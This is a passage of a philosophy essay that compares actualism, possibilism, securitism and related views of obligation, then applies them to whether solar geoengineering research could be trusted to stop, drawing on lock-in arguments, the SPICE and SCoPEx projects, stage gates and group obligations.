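Portmore's 2011 version of securitism adds a condition about the agent's state of mind. Roughly, a course of action is "scrupulously securable" if she would carry it out given some intention and some set of permissible beliefs and desires. She must have the capacity to form that intention and those attitudes, and it must be true that she would form them if she knew the relevant facts and responded to them as she should.

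Suppose that at two o'clock someone can make sure he eats a healthy dinner at six, and not pizza, only by believing that his life depends on it. The belief is irrational, so the healthy dinner is not scrupulously securable, and he has no obligation at two o'clock to eat it. However, an intention can secure a course of action without describing all of it. A new doctoral student can't yet intend to write about an idea she hasn't come across, but a doctorate may still be securable for her if some intention she can form now would lead to one.

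Cohen and Timmerman object that this lets too much count as changeable. In their example, General Ripper can press a button at 12:01 and again at 12:02. If he presses it both times, nothing happens. If he presses it neither time, an innocent man called Idris gets an electric shock. If he presses it only once, Idris gets the shock and the world is destroyed. Ripper hates Idris so much that whatever he intends at noon, he will not press the button at 12:02. If he had decent attitudes, he would press it both times, so on Portmore's view he ought to press it at 12:01, even though the world would then be destroyed.

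They prefer a narrower test, intentional control, which is limited to what would follow from intentions that Ripper can form as he actually is. On this test he ought to leave the button alone. Their reason is that nobody can change a desire or belief at will, as one can make a decision. Portmore, however, argues in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control* that we control attitudes that respond to reasons in the same relevant sense as we control actions, even though we form those attitudes involuntarily.

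Both tests have drawbacks. If Ripper's hatred counts as something he could drop at noon, securitism begins to recommend disasters, as possibilism does. Securitism excuses him, as actualism would, if his hatred counts as fixed. So "what the agent can now secure" describes a range of positions rather than a single midpoint between the two older views, depending on how much of her psychology we treat as within her control.

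### Does securitism excuse the incorrigible?

Even on the narrower test, a bad enough character reduces what a person has to do. Timmerman and Cohen, in *Moral Obligations*, give the case of Gabi, who has 500 dollars and plans to buy a games console tomorrow. Tomorrow she could save three lives with the money instead, just by deciding to do so then. But no intention she can form today would get her to do it. Knowing this, she buys the console today to avoid doing anything wrong.

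A securitist has to accept that Gabi may buy the console today, because she can't now secure the rescue, even though buying it tomorrow would be wrong. In a variant where the three people would die painlessly if she bought it today but in agony if she bought it tomorrow, the securitist must also say that she ought to buy it today. A more generous person in the same position would have to keep the money and save the three people.

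The securitist can point out that the excuse covers fewer cases than it seems to. If Gabi could hand the money to a friend who would use it for the rescue, then the rescue would be securable, and she ought to hand it over. The case depends on supposing that she can do nothing of the kind, and then telling her today that she ought to save the lives tomorrow gives her no way to bring the rescue about. That seems a good defence of what securitists say about Gabi's decision, but it does little to excuse Gabi herself. On this view she has done nothing wrong, although she will have let three people die for a console when she could have saved them.

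Jacob Ross found another awkward result for Portmore's securitism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his case, Sally has an impeccable character, but kidnappers will corrupt it through no fault of hers. In five years she will be able to refrain from killing anyone, but no intention she forms today would ensure that she does. The best she can secure today is killing one person rather than two. Securitism then implies that, as of today, she ought to kill one person in five years, but that when the day comes she ought to kill nobody.

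Ross avoids this by restricting which acts today's options can make obligatory. If Sally's later intentions will still affect whether she does something, she is not obliged to do it just because it belongs to the best course she can secure today. Whether she kills depends on what she intends in five years, so she is never obliged to kill. A more stubborn securitist can reply that Sally cannot now secure a future in which she kills nobody, and that she should treat the parts of her future she can't secure as she would treat other people's futures.

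### More than one "ought"

Gabi's case is hard because two judgements seem right. Given what she is like, it is better that she buy the console today, but she ought to save the three people. Several philosophers have tried to keep both judgements by recognising more than one kind of obligation.

Greenspan and Zimmerman do this with conditional obligations, such as Procrastinate's obligation to decline given that she won't write the review. These help with a problem about advice. If Procrastinate asks a friend who knows she would neglect the review, the friend should surely tell her to decline. Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this but thinks the advice is false. He compares the case to dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we had better not tell him to turn right. With conditional obligations, the friend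 doesn't have to lie, because "if you aren't going to write it, decline" is true.

But suppose the weak-willed professor agrees with her friend that she won't write it. Philosophers call the step from there to the conclusion that she ought to decline "detachment". If possibilists allow it, they accept the actualist's verdict as well as their own, which conflicts with it. If they refuse, the conditional doesn't answer her question. Refusing seems right for the dishonest professor, who can make the condition false today by changing her mind. It is much less convincing for the weak-willed one, because no resolution she can make would make it false.

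Michael McKinsey (1979) ranks obligations by level. Suppose Ben can press nothing, which kills nobody, or press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively. If he presses the third, McKinsey holds that he violates a primary obligation to press nothing, a secondary obligation to press the first and a tertiary obligation to press the second. If he presses the second, he violates only the first two obligations, and if he presses nothing, he has no lower-level obligations to violate. On this view, Procrastinate's primary obligation is to agree and write, as possibilists say, and her secondary obligation is to decline.

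The levels reflect that some wrong acts are worse than others, but the number of violations is a bad measure of how much worse. If the first two buttons were removed, Ben would violate only one obligation by killing three people, whereas with them he violates three. The formal definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also seems to have an odd consequence. When all the buttons are present and Ben can press at most one, it gives him a fourth-level obligation to press the third button, which he fulfils. Restricting the levels to options better than what he will actually do would remove that result. Even then, Procrastinate would have one obligation to agree and another to decline, and she would still have to choose between them.

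Goldman's 1978 paper has just two levels of obligation. G+ governs primary obligations, and a principle like the old G* governs secondary ones. The dishonest professor's primary obligation is to agree and write. Her secondary obligation, which takes her malice as given, is to decline. It is better for her to meet the secondary obligation than to meet neither.

In the simplest form of Timmerman and Cohen's hybridism, a person *morally* ought to do what the possibilist says and *practically* ought to do what limits her wrongdoing, given her failings. Sometimes, then, she practically ought to do something wrong now to prevent herself from doing something worse later. *Moral Obligations* restricts the practical "ought" to courses of action under the agent's intentional control, so that its requirements don't conflict. The weak-willed professor morally ought to agree and write, but practically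 ought to decline. If waiting would only make the three people's deaths more painful, Gabi practically ought to buy the console today, but she is still open to criticism because she morally ought to save them.

Timmerman and Cohen themselves raise the objection that a theory with two unrelated obligations looks ad hoc. They respond with two more developed versions, one with two moral obligations and the other with two moral "oughts", only one of which is an obligation. Another worry is that hybridism may settle the dispute by assigning each side a different question. It uses securitism to tell the weak-willed professor what to do and possibilism to judge whether she has done wrong, so possibilists who meant their view as a guide to action have lost the dispute. Timmerman and Cohen acknowledge that their notion of action-guidance, which concerns minimising wrongdoing in one's present circumstances,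 is "somewhat non-standard". Still, the division seems reasonable, because what to do about Gabi's failings today and whether to hold them against her are different questions, and securitism goes wrong about Gabi mainly when we use it to answer the second.

### Probabilism

All these views assume that there is a fact about what Procrastinate would freely do if she agreed. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman deny that there is such a fact. They borrow the philosopher Helen Steward's idea that acting freely means settling a question that nothing has settled before. If it is already true on Monday that Procrastinate would neglect the review on Friday, and that truth can't change, she has nothing left to settle on Friday.

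They also ask what could make such a statement true in advance. If the laws of nature and her present circumstances guarantee the neglect, they think it isn't free. If the future already exists, as eternalists about time believe, the neglect is again already settled. If nothing in the world makes the statement true, they see no reason to accept it. Instead, it can be true on Monday that there is a certain objective probability that she would write the review.

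Under probabilism, the agent ought to choose, from the earliest free decisions open to her, the one with the highest expected value. A decision's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. With the values used above, Procrastinate ought to agree if the chance that she would then write is more than 50%.

The view also responds to the stakes, as Cohen and Timmerman show with a doctor called Stella, who can cure Bob by giving him two injections. In one version, the first injection alone would kill him, but with no injections he would only stay ill. In another, the first injection alone would kill him today, but he will die tomorrow anyway unless she cures him. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance she would give the second injection after the first. In the first version, let a cure be worth 10, staying ill 9, and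 death −1,000. In the second, let a cure be worth 10, death tomorrow −1,000, and death today −1,001.

- **If Bob would otherwise stay ill**, starting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1,000) = −798, against 9 for doing nothing. She ought not to start.
- **If Bob would otherwise die tomorrow**, starting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−1,001) = −798.8, against −1,000 for doing nothing. She ought to start.

These verdicts seem right. A possibilist tells Stella to start in both versions, and an actualist who takes it as a fact that she would stop halfway tells her not to start in either. If the future is open, probabilism gets both versions right with a single "ought", and it never recommends an act that is certain to end in disaster when a better one is available.

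This position relies on a good deal of contested metaphysics. It requires both determinism and eternalism to be false, whereas most writers on actualism and possibilism seem to assume that freedom is compatible with determinism. It also requires free choices to have objective probabilities, which some philosophers who believe in an open future deny. Cohen and Timmerman say that if there are, after all, facts about what people would freely do, some form of hybridism is the most plausible view.

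Probabilism also remains open to the complaint about excuses in some cases. Cohen and Timmerman answer it for cases in which Stella *cannot* give the second injection, since nobody is obligated to do the impossible. But when the chance is 20%, she can give it, and in the first version her unreliability still releases her from an obligation to cure Bob that a dependable doctor would have.

The two verdicts about Stella also don't require an open future. A securitist who believes that there is a fact about what she would do, but doesn't know it, can put 20% on her finishing the course and make the same calculation. The metaphysics affects what the 20% means. For the securitist it measures ignorance of how Stella would act, while for Cohen and Timmerman there is no fact about that until she chooses.

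## Can a research programme count on itself to stop?

Suppose a laboratory is deciding whether to begin a programme on SAI. The best course would be to start and then stop if the results were bad. Not starting would be second best, and starting and then carrying on regardless would be worst. The people running the programme, rather than governments, would be the ones failing to stop, so this is the closest that geoengineering research comes to the case of Professor Procrastinate and her review.

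If the team would in fact fail to stop when it should, an actualist says that it ought not to start. A possibilist says that it ought to start, because it could stop and nobody would be forcing it to continue. A securitist says that the answer depends on whether the founders could do something today that would make the team stop later. In a small, disciplined group, a sincere resolution might be enough. Otherwise, the founders might sign a contract that ends the funding unless an outside panel renews it. On this view, they ought to take such a step and start if one would work, and otherwise they ought not to start.

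Procrastinate always has a review to write, whereas the laboratory has to stop only if the results are bad. To see how much this matters, take some invented numbers. Let not starting be worth 0, good results 10, stopping after bad results −1 (for the wasted money) and carrying on after bad results −100. Suppose that bad results are as likely as good ones, and let *p* be the chance that the team would stop if it got them. Starting is then worth:

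0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × [*p* × (−1) + (1 − *p*) × (−100)] = 49.5*p* − 45

This is positive only if *p* is above about 91%. But if carrying on would be worth −10 instead of −100, the total is 4.5*p*, and starting is worthwhile even if the team would very probably not stop. (A possibilist of Zimmerman's kind would set *p* at 1 in both versions, since stopping is up to the team, and would tell it to start.)

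If carrying on would be disastrous enough, even a one-in-ten chance that the team would fail to stop is a sufficient objection to the research. But a critic has to show that failure is more than merely possible, because any research team could fail to stop.

### Why people might carry on

Writers on geoengineering have described many pressures to continue research, and Andow (2023) lists them in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*. Scientists generally want their projects to go on. People like to justify what they have already spent, even when they can't get it back. A new programme usually creates institutions whose job is to promote it, and even harmless early research creates a group of scientists with a reason to lobby for the next stage.

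Commercial interests can add to the pressure. A patent on a delivery system earns little unless someone wants to use the system, and investors generally want a return. The startup Make Sunsets would have to give up its income from cooling credits if it concluded that its sulphur dioxide balloons were a bad idea. The European Union's funding for research on detecting bad use creates less of this problem, since a detection programme can be justified even if no one starts cooling the planet.

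A team can carry on in good faith. Results in this field will often be ambiguous, and someone who has spent ten years on a technique can believe that one more experiment would settle the matter. But similar pressures exist throughout science, and plenty of projects end anyway, so the list of reasons a team might carry on doesn't show how often one would.

### McKinnon on lock-in

A society is locked in to a technology when people keep it because abandoning it would be costly, rather than because it is good. In *Sleepwalking Into Lock-in*, the political theorist Catriona McKinnon gives the carbon-intensive economy as an example and describes four kinds of feedback that could lock a society in to solar geoengineering.

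Two of the four things that can make a research programme hard to stop are economic. Programmes are expensive to start, so once funders have paid for one, even a better rival finds it harder to get started. The established programme also learns from its own work, which widens its lead. The third is psychological. People get used to what exists, and children who grew up during a long global test might not miss the blue skies their parents remembered. The fourth is competition between countries, since each new national programme gives other countries a reason to speed up theirs. McKinnon compares this to the nuclear arms race. She also argues that field testing eventually requires deploying the technology worldwide, so a research programme that runs its full course includes deployment.

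The economic feedbacks support the argument less than they seem to. They explain why one programme would crowd out another, which McKinnon treats as one form of lock-in, but not why anyone would continue either programme after bad results. Competition between countries is more worrying, because a team that found serious risks might continue for fear that a rival would. The psychological feedback also matters, but its strongest form arises only once global cooling is under way.

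McKinnon assesses the risk of lock-in using a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, who holds that people should sometimes guard against a danger without knowing its exact probability. The possible losses must be massive, people must understand well how they would come about, the conditions for this must be accumulating, and prevention must not cost too much. McKinnon takes the last condition for granted. For her, the massive loss is the rapid warming that would follow if a long deployment suddenly ended. She thinks we understand lock-in well enough to meet the second condition. But she says that whether the conditions for lock-in are accumulating is an entirely empirical question and "very far from settled", although there is some evidence that assessments of geoengineering already consider too narrow a range of options.

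By her own account, then, McKinnon has described how a programme could fail to stop, but has not shown that one probably would. In keeping with this, she calls for continuous checks for signs of lock-in and rules that let someone slow or shut down research quickly and cheaply, rather than for a moratorium.

She also argues that leaving out these rules would be wrong even if all went well. In her example, governments encourage research in 2020 without them, the research locks in deployment from 2060, and a careful phase-out begins in 2160. By 2300 the temperature is stable and nobody has suffered a sudden stop. McKinnon thinks people in 2300 could still complain that their predecessors had gambled with their safety, just as a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still done wrong. The complaint concerns what people in 2020 had reason to believe, so an actualist can't answer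 it by saying that starting was objectively right given how it turned out. People in 2020 could also have started the same research with a shutdown rule.

### Callies on the slippery slope

Daniel Callies, a philosopher who hopes the world never has to use SAI, is less worried. Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope*, sets out the argument against research as follows:

1. Research into SAI will end in deployment.
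2. The moral reasons against ever deploying it are decisive.
3. So nobody should do the research.

The reasons against deployment would have to be decisive to rule out research. Most people would accept that there are serious reasons against deployment, but serious reasons can be outweighed.

Callies doubts both premises. Against the first, he points out that only one in nine pharmaceutical compounds gets from research to development. He also cites South Africa, which built a working nuclear bomb after a couple of decades of research and then dismantled the programme. On the second, he accepts that there are decisive reasons not to deploy SAI now, but thinks nobody knows enough to say that there always will be. If deployment turned out to be justified, the laboratory would not be failing by carrying on towards it.

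The examples refute the claim that research inevitably leads to deployment. However, they mostly show that people *can* stop, which possibilists and actualists already accept. South Africa is a single case. The pharmaceutical figure looks more like evidence of how often people stop, but some compounds fail because a regulator judges them unsafe, and Callies says no regulatory body was overseeing geoengineering research when he wrote. He grants that the cases differ in significant ways.

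Andow thinks Callies has answered an uncharitable version of the argument, since talk of "inexorable" deployment is hard to take literally. A more reasonable worry is that, once a large programme exists, the decision whether to deploy will not be sensitive enough to the moral reasons against it. Andow therefore replaces the first premise with the claim that there is a *credible threat* of this happening with catastrophic results, and adds that such a threat calls for precautions. Andow concludes that nobody should set up a serious programme without regulation that could counter the momentum.

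This is a better argument, and it describes the laboratory's possible failure almost exactly. But Andow doesn't claim that the threat is credible, only that we should ask whether it is. In 2022 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported low agreement on whether research would create a slippery slope or whether regulators could control it later, and Andow complains that it should have assessed whether there was a credible threat. That seems fair, but "credible" still needs some minimum probability, and the invented numbers above show how much the right minimum depends on the size of the disaster. Tang (2023) says in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research* that research could set off such slides and that how they would happen is understudied, but nobody in this exchange offers a figure for *p*.

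### What happened to actual projects

The most encouraging precedent is ocean iron fertilisation, which means adding iron to the sea so that algae grow and take up carbon dioxide. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker, who favour research, tell its history in Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*. More than a dozen field experiments cast doubt on whether it worked and raised concerns about side effects. Policy reports then became less favourable, and funders turned to other methods. But iron fertilisation disappointed partly because it didn't seem to work well. It would probably be harder to give up a technique that cooled the planet as promised but had bad effects on rainfall somewhere else.

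In 2012 the partners in Britain's SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) jointly called off its outdoor trial before it had produced any results. The project had planned to pump 150 litres of pure water one kilometre up a hose hanging from a balloon, to see how the balloon and its tether behaved. Explaining the decision in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to decision not to launch the 1km balloon* (2012), Matthew Watson, who led the project, said that there were no international rules for such work and that he personally thought even a harmless demonstration was somewhat premature, though many colleagues disagreed.

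Another reason was a patent application for the delivery technology. Physics World's *Geoengineering balloon trial cancelled* names two Cambridge engineers, Hugh Hunt and Chris Burgoyne, among the applicants. They had applied before anyone proposed SPICE, and The Conversation reports that the funders knew about the application before awarding the £1.6 million grant. But some team members learned the details only a year into the project. Watson was uncomfortable with this, although nobody accused the applicants of wrongdoing. Resolving the patent and governance questions would take time, and a delayed trial would be of little use to the rest of the project.

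SPICE's main funder, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, also required a stage gate, a set of conditions that the project had to meet before the trial could go ahead. According to the climate scientist Peter Cox, the team had to complete enough public consultation to pass the gate and never did. Hunt, also a member of the SPICE team, said that the council had taken a very long time and that the researchers had "had enough of waiting". The gate did keep the balloon on the ground, but the council never gave a final refusal, and the partners themselves ended the trial.

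Environmental groups had also written to Britain's climate minister to object. In *A modest defense of scientific research into geoengineering strategies*, Winsberg (2020) calls the outcome mostly "overdetermined" and adds doubts about the safety of part of the apparatus to the causes. The laboratory and computer work continued, and Hunt hoped to run a similar test later, outside SPICE.

Harvard's Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx) would have released tiny quantities of reflective particles into the stratosphere to study their effects. Frank Keutsch and David Keith started it, and Harvard set up an external advisory committee for it in 2019. A flight planned in Sweden was postponed in April 2021 after objections from Indigenous and environmental groups. In March 2024, about ten years after the experiment was conceived, Keutsch announced that he was no longer pursuing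 it. Frumkin and Peng report in *The Harvard Crimson* that the committee published its final report on the same day. The timing doesn't show that the committee ended the project or that a rule required Keutsch to stop.

SPICE therefore comes closest to stopping under its own rules, but the rule only held the trial back until the partners gave up. Neither project tests lock-in well, because both were small compared with the programme that Reflective proposes. Bad findings did not end either project. Opponents who can stop a harmless experiment might also stop a valuable one, but the laboratory's best course requires it to tell good results from bad.

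Bodansky and Parker also point out that Britain's three publicly funded projects ended in 2014 and that the government had not renewed them as of 2021. This may be a more useful lesson than either cancellation. When a fixed-term grant runs out, the work ends unless someone else decides to continue it, so the researchers don't have to decide to stop.

### Can stage gates make stopping securable?

A stage gate uses the same idea more deliberately. If the founders expect their resolve to fade, they can give the later decision to people who control the money and have no stake in continuing. Callies proposes a regulatory body that would approve or refuse the move from laboratory tests to field trials, and then the move from field trials to small-scale deployment. The World Health Organization has recommended a similar system for testing genetically modified mosquitoes.

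Callies adds that the panel could decide by majority, by supermajority or unanimously. The choice can make a large difference. If five members judge independently and each has a 40% chance of wrongly approving a bad programme, a majority would approve it about 32% of the time, but all five would do so only about 1% of the time. But a unanimity rule also blocks good programmes. If each member has an 80% chance of approving a good programme, a majority would pass it about 94% of the time and a unanimous panel only about 33%.

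Real panel members don't judge independently, especially if they all come from the field they are regulating. Two of Callies's other suggestions may help. One, from Keith and two colleagues, is to pay a "red team" to look for faults in the work of the "blue team" developing the technology. The other is to give the public an official role in the decision, as a check on insiders who might fail to stop research when they should.

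Gates also have to come early. After decades of heavy cooling, a sudden stop would be so dangerous that the people in charge might be right to carry on with a programme that nobody should have started. By then only a gradual phase-out would be safe, and that would require many more years of good conduct. The gate before "monitored cooling" is therefore the most important one in Reflective's plan.

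Even a well-designed gate works only if later people leave it in place. By the end of a multi-year research phase, the programme may have a new director, new staff and a new panel. The founders can't form intentions for these people. They can only leave rules, contracts and budgets, which their successors may be able to change.

This weakens the comparison with Procrastinate, since a founder who declines to start a programme because her successors wouldn't stop it is not citing a vice of her own. But if she will choose the first successors and decide how much their salaries depend on continuing, she may be able to prevent the failure she predicts.

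## Should other people's wrongdoing be treated like one's own?

A researcher can either finish or abandon the work that would make SAI usable. If she finishes, one policymaker will decide what to do with the results. Let well-used research be worth 10, abandoned research 5 and misused research 0. Suppose for now that he could use the research well but would freely misuse it, whatever she said or did. Does a possibilist have to tell her to finish?

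It can look that way. Possibilists don't let Procrastinate decline on the ground that she would neglect a review she is able to write, and the policymaker is just as able to behave well. But possibilism, as Feldman and Zimmerman define it, concerns the best that one agent can do. Applied to the researcher, it works as follows:

1. List the courses of action that she could carry out herself. Here there are two, finishing and abandoning the work.
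2. For each course, ask what everyone else would do in response. If she finished, the policymaker would misuse the results. If she abandoned the work, he would have nothing to misuse.
3. Rank the outcomes. Finishing leads to 0 and abandoning leads to 5.
4. She ought to follow the best course on the list, so she ought to abandon the work.

The researcher's list does not include "finish the research and use it well", because she cannot use it. Procrastinate's list does include agreeing and writing, because agreeing puts her in a position to write. But the researcher will never be able to run the government's cooling programme. In Feldman's terms, the world worth 10 is possible but not accessible to her.

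Woodard includes this asymmetry in his definition of possibilism, which considers how other people *would* respond but how the agent herself *could best* respond. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Zimmerman's explanation that what "matters, according to possibilism, is what one can control". Zimmerman was answering a different complaint, about Woodard's unused plane ticket and whether possibilists treat prudence and morality alike, but his remark applies at least as well to other people, whose choices are usually further from an agent's control than her own.

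Possibilists' treatment of examples fits this reading. In Zimmerman's 1996 chapter *Actualism and possibilism*, Rick, a lazy book reviewer, could decline an invitation and leave the review to someone less qualified "who would get the job done". Zimmerman describes the substitute by what the substitute would do, although presumably the substitute could also review the book badly or brilliantly.

Advice is an even clearer case. Feldman and Erik Carlson don't let Procrastinate assume that she won't write the review, but they let a friend advising her assume it, because nothing the friend says would get her to write it.

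Individual possibilists and actualists can agree that the researcher should abandon the work. They can also agree that the policymaker ought to use it well if he gets it, so her planning around his misconduct doesn't excuse him.

Actualists and possibilists also agree when it is uncertain what the policymaker will do. If there is a chance *q* that he would use the research well, finishing it is worth 10*q*, and both sides say that the researcher ought to finish if *q* is above 50%. A possibilist who works with expected values, as Zimmerman does, ignores the chance that the researcher will be lazy but counts the chance that the policymaker will misbehave.

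A researcher who says "they could use this properly, so I should carry on" therefore needs something more than possibilism about her own conduct.

### What the two of them could do together

Group possibilism would support her. It applies possibilism to what several agents could do together, rather than what one could do alone. Together, the researcher and the policymaker could bring about the outcome worth 10. On the strict version, each ought to do their part in the best joint plan whether or not the other will. The researcher would be planning for what Clark calls full compliance.

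Whether possibilism can be extended in this way depends on why someone is a possibilist. If the reason is that people control their own future acts, it doesn't apply here, because the researcher doesn't control the policymaker. Woodard suggests a different reason. Most reasons for an act come from what it would cause or from its own merits, but an act may also be worth doing because it is part of a good pattern of action, even if the rest of the pattern never happens. He credits the suggestion to Jackson's 1987 essay *Group Morality*. If Procrastinate has a reason to agree because agreeing is part of a good pattern, it isn't obvious that every act in the pattern has to be hers.

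Regan (1980), in *Utilitarianism and Co-operation*, gives a reason to look beyond individuals. He imagines two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button to push or leave alone. Neither can influence the other. The outcomes are worth the following:

| | Poof pushes | Poof doesn't push |
|---|---|---|
| **Whiff pushes** | 10 | 0 |
| **Whiff doesn't push** | 0 | 6 |

Suppose that neither pushes. If Whiff alone pushed, the total would fall from 6 to 0, so he does the best he can, given what Poof is doing, by not pushing. The same is true of Poof. Act-utilitarians, who say that each person should do whatever has the best consequences in the circumstances, can't fault either of them, even though the total would have been 10 if both had pushed.

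The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought that act-utilitarians would avoid this. He thought that if both people are rational and well-meaning, and each knows this about the other, they will surely both push. Regan agrees that in some sense it's obvious what they should do, but denies that act-utilitarianism makes it obvious. If Poof doesn't push, for whatever reason, the theory requires Whiff not to push either.

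A researcher and a policymaker could get stuck in the same way if they had to start work at the same time. Suppose the policymaker needs years to write rules for using SAI, and the researcher needs the same years for her research. Research with rules is worth 10, neither is worth 6, rules without research are worth 5 (because of the wasted effort), and research without rules is worth 0. If neither starts, each is doing the best they can given what the other is doing, so people who always take each other's conduct as fixed may never start.

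The original case is different because the policymaker chooses after he has seen the research. Using it well is then worth 10 and misusing it 0, so he would do wrong by misusing it, even by act-utilitarian standards. Regan's puzzle is about people who do nothing wrong individually and still fail together, and it doesn't show that the researcher should ignore someone's plain misconduct.

In what Regan calls co-operative utilitarianism, each person first identifies who else is willing and able to co-operate in producing the best consequences. She then does her part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. The economist Roy Harrod had similarly suggested that before joining in a practice such as promise-keeping, people should check whether enough others will take part to make it worthwhile. The online post *Co-operative Utilitarianism* explains that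 if Poof has decided for reasons of his own not to push, Whiff shouldn't push either.

The researcher would therefore check whether the policymaker is willing, find that he isn't, and abandon the work. Regan's theory makes a difference only when both are willing. A researcher who simply assumed that the policymaker was unwilling would have skipped the first step, and the two of them might needlessly end up with 6.

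### From "we ought" to "I ought"

A strict group possibilist goes further than Regan and infers "I ought to do my part" from "we ought to do this together", even when the others won't do theirs. The inference resembles the distribution principle, by which Procrastinate ought to agree if she ought to agree and write. But the group inference goes from what the pair ought to do to what one member ought to do, and the distribution principle doesn't cover that step.

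*Precis of Utopophobia* (Estlund 2020) tests this question with a case about two surgeons, Slice and Patch. A patient will die, though not painfully, unless Slice cuts him open and Patch stitches him up. If Slice cuts and nobody stitches, the patient will die in agony. Each surgeon will go golfing whatever the other does. It seems that Slice and Patch ought to save the patient, but it would be horrible to conclude that Slice ought to cut, when the only result would be a more painful death.

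Strict group possibilists could try the reply that Woodard offered possibilists about a man who promises to help a charity and doesn't turn up. They might say the disaster would be Patch's fault for not stitching. This reply works much less well for two people than for one. The man can avoid the disaster by following all the advice given to him, but Slice could follow all of hers and still leave the patient in agony. It seems reasonable to tell someone to begin what she can finish herself, but that doesn't support telling her to begin something only another person can finish.

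One could also try to connect the group to its members by giving each member a share of the credit for what they achieve. Regan attributes this idea to Peter Singer and others, and gives a counterexample. At least 60 people must join in to produce a benefit worth 50, and anyone who stays out can produce 1 on his own. Fifty-nine have already joined. If Jones joins, his share is 50/60, or about 0.83, which is less than 1. So on this approach he should stay out, although joining would secure the whole 50. The approach wouldn't help the researcher anyway, because there would be no benefit to share if the policymaker misused her work.

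Estlund's own interest is in why the surgeons' case seems wrong at all. Three claims about it are each plausible, but they can't all be true:

- It is morally wrong if the patient is left to die.
- If something is morally wrong, then somebody had an obligation to act differently.
- Neither surgeon had an obligation to act differently, since Slice shouldn't cut if nobody will stitch and Patch has nothing to stitch.

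He rejects the second and says that some moral requirements aren't anyone's obligation. On his view, there is a "plural requirement" that Slice cuts and Patch stitches if three conditions hold: Patch is obligated to stitch if Slice cuts, Slice is obligated to cut if Patch stitches, and it ought to be that both happen.

The researcher and the policymaker meet the same conditions. If she finishes the work, he is obligated to use it well, and if he would use it well, she is obligated to finish it. It also ought to be the case that she finishes it and he uses it well, since no other outcome would be as good. So we can say that "they ought to" develop SAI and use it properly, but it doesn't follow that she ought to develop it.

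In *Replies to critics* (2020), Estlund makes the same point about whole societies. Suppose justice requires a society to build certain institutions and comply with them. He says it doesn't follow that the society is required to build them, since that probably depends on whether people will comply. But he thinks the joint requirement comes first. Requirements that make allowance for wrongdoing arise only because somebody is violating one that makes no such allowance. If justice consisted only of what people should do given everyone's failings, institutions suited to a population of incurable racists would be perfectly just.

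Readers who don't want to believe in requirements that nobody is under could say instead that both surgeons have a serious fault, since Slice would have gone golfing even if Patch had been ready to stitch. That may explain much of the feeling that somebody has wronged the patient, but on either explanation, Slice shouldn't cut. The policymaker would have a similar fault even if the researcher never gave him anything to misuse.

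### Can the others' duty still count for something?

On a more moderate view, the researcher has a reason to finish because finishing is part of a good joint plan, but other reasons can outweigh it. Woodard recommends moderate views of this sort about a single person's later acts to people with possibilist sympathies. He leaves open whether the patterns of action that give people reasons can include other people's acts, and whether those people must be willing to co-operate. If they must be, the policymaker's unwillingness removes the researcher's reason.

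Suppose it doesn't. One crude way to weigh the reasons is to count the 5 points the joint plan would gain over abandoning the work in favour of finishing, and the 5 points the predicted misuse would lose against it. If both kinds of reason have equal weight, they tie. But if misuse were worth −100, there would be 105 points against finishing and still only 5 in favour. The joint plan could then decide the matter only if it had far more weight than the actual consequences.

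Rule consequentialists run into the same problem. They say that people should follow the best set of rules, and Woodard points out that in normal cases this means doing one's part even when others won't. In his example, as in the research case, one person (Smith) chooses first and another (Jones) chooses second. However, he says that all the leading versions of rule consequentialism allow exceptions when the stakes are very high. So a rule consequentialist could tell a researcher to trust policymakers with something whose misuse would be a nuisance. But if misusing SAI would be a disaster, as many of its critics believe, most rule consequentialists would stop telling her to ignore what policymakers would do.

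### Lawford-Smith on people who won't do what they ought

In *Non-Ideal Accessibility*, Lawford-Smith (2013) asks what people should do when they, or others, will not do what they ideally ought to. She thinks moral theory should cover every option "all the way down". Countries ought to leave their remaining oil in the ground, for instance, but if they won't, they ought at least to turn it into plastics or other lasting materials rather than burn it.

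Lawford-Smith regards it as uncontroversial that if one person can do something only after another person acts, and the other person won't act, the first has no obligation to do it. She also claims, more controversially, that people should sometimes be able to use predictions about themselves in the same way. In her version of the Procrastinate case, the professor, David, has an assistant, Adam. Adam knows that David has never finished a book review, so he turns down a new request on David's behalf. Nobody objects to this, but if David turned it down for the same reason, philosophers would accuse him of excusing himself from an obligation. Lawford-Smith finds it odd that only Adam can use the information.

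A possibilist can reply that both men have the same information, but only David can write the review. That is a fair answer as long as David really could write it by deciding to. Lawford-Smith's proposal is aimed mainly at people for whom trying isn't enough. She replaces "ought implies can" with something like "ought implies would probably succeed if one tried". More exactly, an outcome S is non-ideally accessible to an agent *x* if and only if

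max_A P(S | A) > *z*

Here A ranges over the actions available to *x*, and the left-hand side is the probability of S given whichever action makes S most likely. The threshold *z* varies with context. If S is not accessible in this sense, *x* has no obligation to bring it about.

The definition is useful here because it is relative to an agent. Suppose the policymaker would have a 90% chance of using SAI well if he tried, but he is so unlikely to try that the researcher can't raise the chance of good use above 10%. With a threshold of 50%, good use is accessible to him but not to her. She can consistently say that he ought to use SAI well and that she has no obligation to rely on his doing so.

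Lawford-Smith makes allowance for repeated failure despite trying, pathology, relatively fixed personality traits and weakness of will over time, but not for someone who simply decides not to do what he ought. She says that China and the United States should have co-operated on emissions at the Copenhagen climate meeting but decided not to. Because they could have, her account still implies that they ought to co-operate, and she admits that it gives no guidance on what they should do instead. We might want to add that they should at least not count other countries' cuts as their own credits. The researcher doesn't face this lack of guidance, because the decision she expects is not hers.

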